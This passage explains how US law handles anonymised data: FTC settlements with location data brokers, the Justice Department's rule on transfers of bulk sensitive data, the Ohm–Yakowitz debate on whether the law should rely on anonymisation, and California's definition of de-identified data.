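The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) instead uses its power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. It can argue that selling location records without names exposes people to harm, without having to show that the records meet a legal definition of personal data.

In 2024 the FTC brought cases against the data brokers X-Mode, InMarket, Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla, whose records identified phones by advertising codes instead of names. InMarket sorted people into groups such as "Christian church goers" for advertisers, according to the FTC, and Gravy Analytics sold inferences about people's health, politics and religion based on the places they had visited. The FTC thus objected to both the tracking of phones and the labels the brokers derived from it.

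All four companies settled. The FTC made the X-Mode and InMarket orders final in spring 2024, and the other two in January 2025. Such orders normally last 20 years, but each binds only the company named in it. The X-Mode order lets the company keep old location data if it de-identifies the data, although a few location points can single out most people's movements.

The FTC sued Kochava, another broker, in 2022 over location data that could reveal visits to clinics, shelters and places of worship. Kochava contested the case, and a federal judge dismissed the original complaint in 2023 but allowed an amended version to proceed in February 2024.

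### A rule that ignores the label

A US Justice Department rule, in effect since April 2025, restricts the transfer of Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, and to companies and people linked to them. Once the amount transferred within a year passes a threshold, the rule applies even if the data is anonymised, coded, de-identified or encrypted.

| Kind of data | Covered above |
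|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints | 1,000 people |
| Health or financial data | 10,000 people |
| Certain linked identifiers, such as names with device codes | 100,000 people |

Location data counts as precise if it is accurate to within 1,000 metres. An American version of the Nagoya dataset, which places 100,000 people in squares about 500 metres wide, would therefore cover a hundred times as many people as the limit, even if it didn't reveal the real places or dates.

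The rule bans companies from selling such data to these buyers, and allows some other dealings, such as employment contracts, if the company takes security measures. It covers anonymised data because a foreign government may be able to identify people by combining the data with other datasets. This makes sense because such an attacker has a state's resources, and a contract or a fine is unlikely to deter it.

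The restriction depends on the buyer. An American company can still sell the same records to another American company. It can also sell them to a buyer in most other countries if the contract forbids resale to the six countries.

### Should the law rely on anonymisation at all?

The legal scholar Paul Ohm argued in *Broken Promises of Privacy* (2010) that the law should not rely on anonymisation to protect privacy. Citing the Weld, AOL and Netflix re-identifications, he wrote that data "can be either useful or perfectly anonymous but never both". He regarded lists of identifiers such as HIPAA's as futile, because researchers keep finding new kinds of information that identify people. He also argued that harm accumulates, because each successful match gives attackers more information to use in the next one.

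Ohm proposed that regulators weigh the risk of data sharing against its benefit in each field, rather than ban it. They would consider how much data there is, whether the release is public, who might want to attack it and how far the recipients can be trusted.

Jane Yakowitz replied in *Tragedy of the Data Commons* (2011) that Ohm and others had exaggerated the danger from research data and neglected the value of the research. She proposed protecting publishers who take basic precautions and punishing people who re-identify others. The low success rates of attacks on well-protected data support her view of the re-identification risk, but they don't measure the risk of inference. A penalty for re-identification works only if someone notices the offence, and an attacker can match the records in private.

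*Context Is Not a Loophole*, which supports judging risk in context, argues that if the law makes anonymisation too unattractive, companies will keep using personal data under heavier and less transparent arrangements. For example, a hospital has less reason to pay for blurring its records if it would face the same duties either way. d'Entremont and colleagues point out that many countries' laws already use tests of realistic risk, such as "serious possibility" and "reasonably foreseeable", so a data holder doesn't have to rule out every theoretical attack.

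The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Ohm's factors also concern context. They differ mainly over what should happen when the risk is low. The GDPR imposes no further duties on a holder whose data pass the test, and the holder usually makes the first assessment itself. IQVIA's assessments came from its own corporate group, and its records went back more than twenty years when the Garante ruled. If duties shrank with the risk but never disappeared, a regulator could still require patients to be told about such a database.

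Under California law, a company can treat data as de-identified only if nobody could reasonably use them to infer information about a particular consumer. The company must also take steps to keep the data from being linked to a consumer, promise publicly not to re-identify anyone, and bind every recipient to the same terms. These conditions still apply after the data leave the company, but they don't bind someone who downloads a public file without signing anything.
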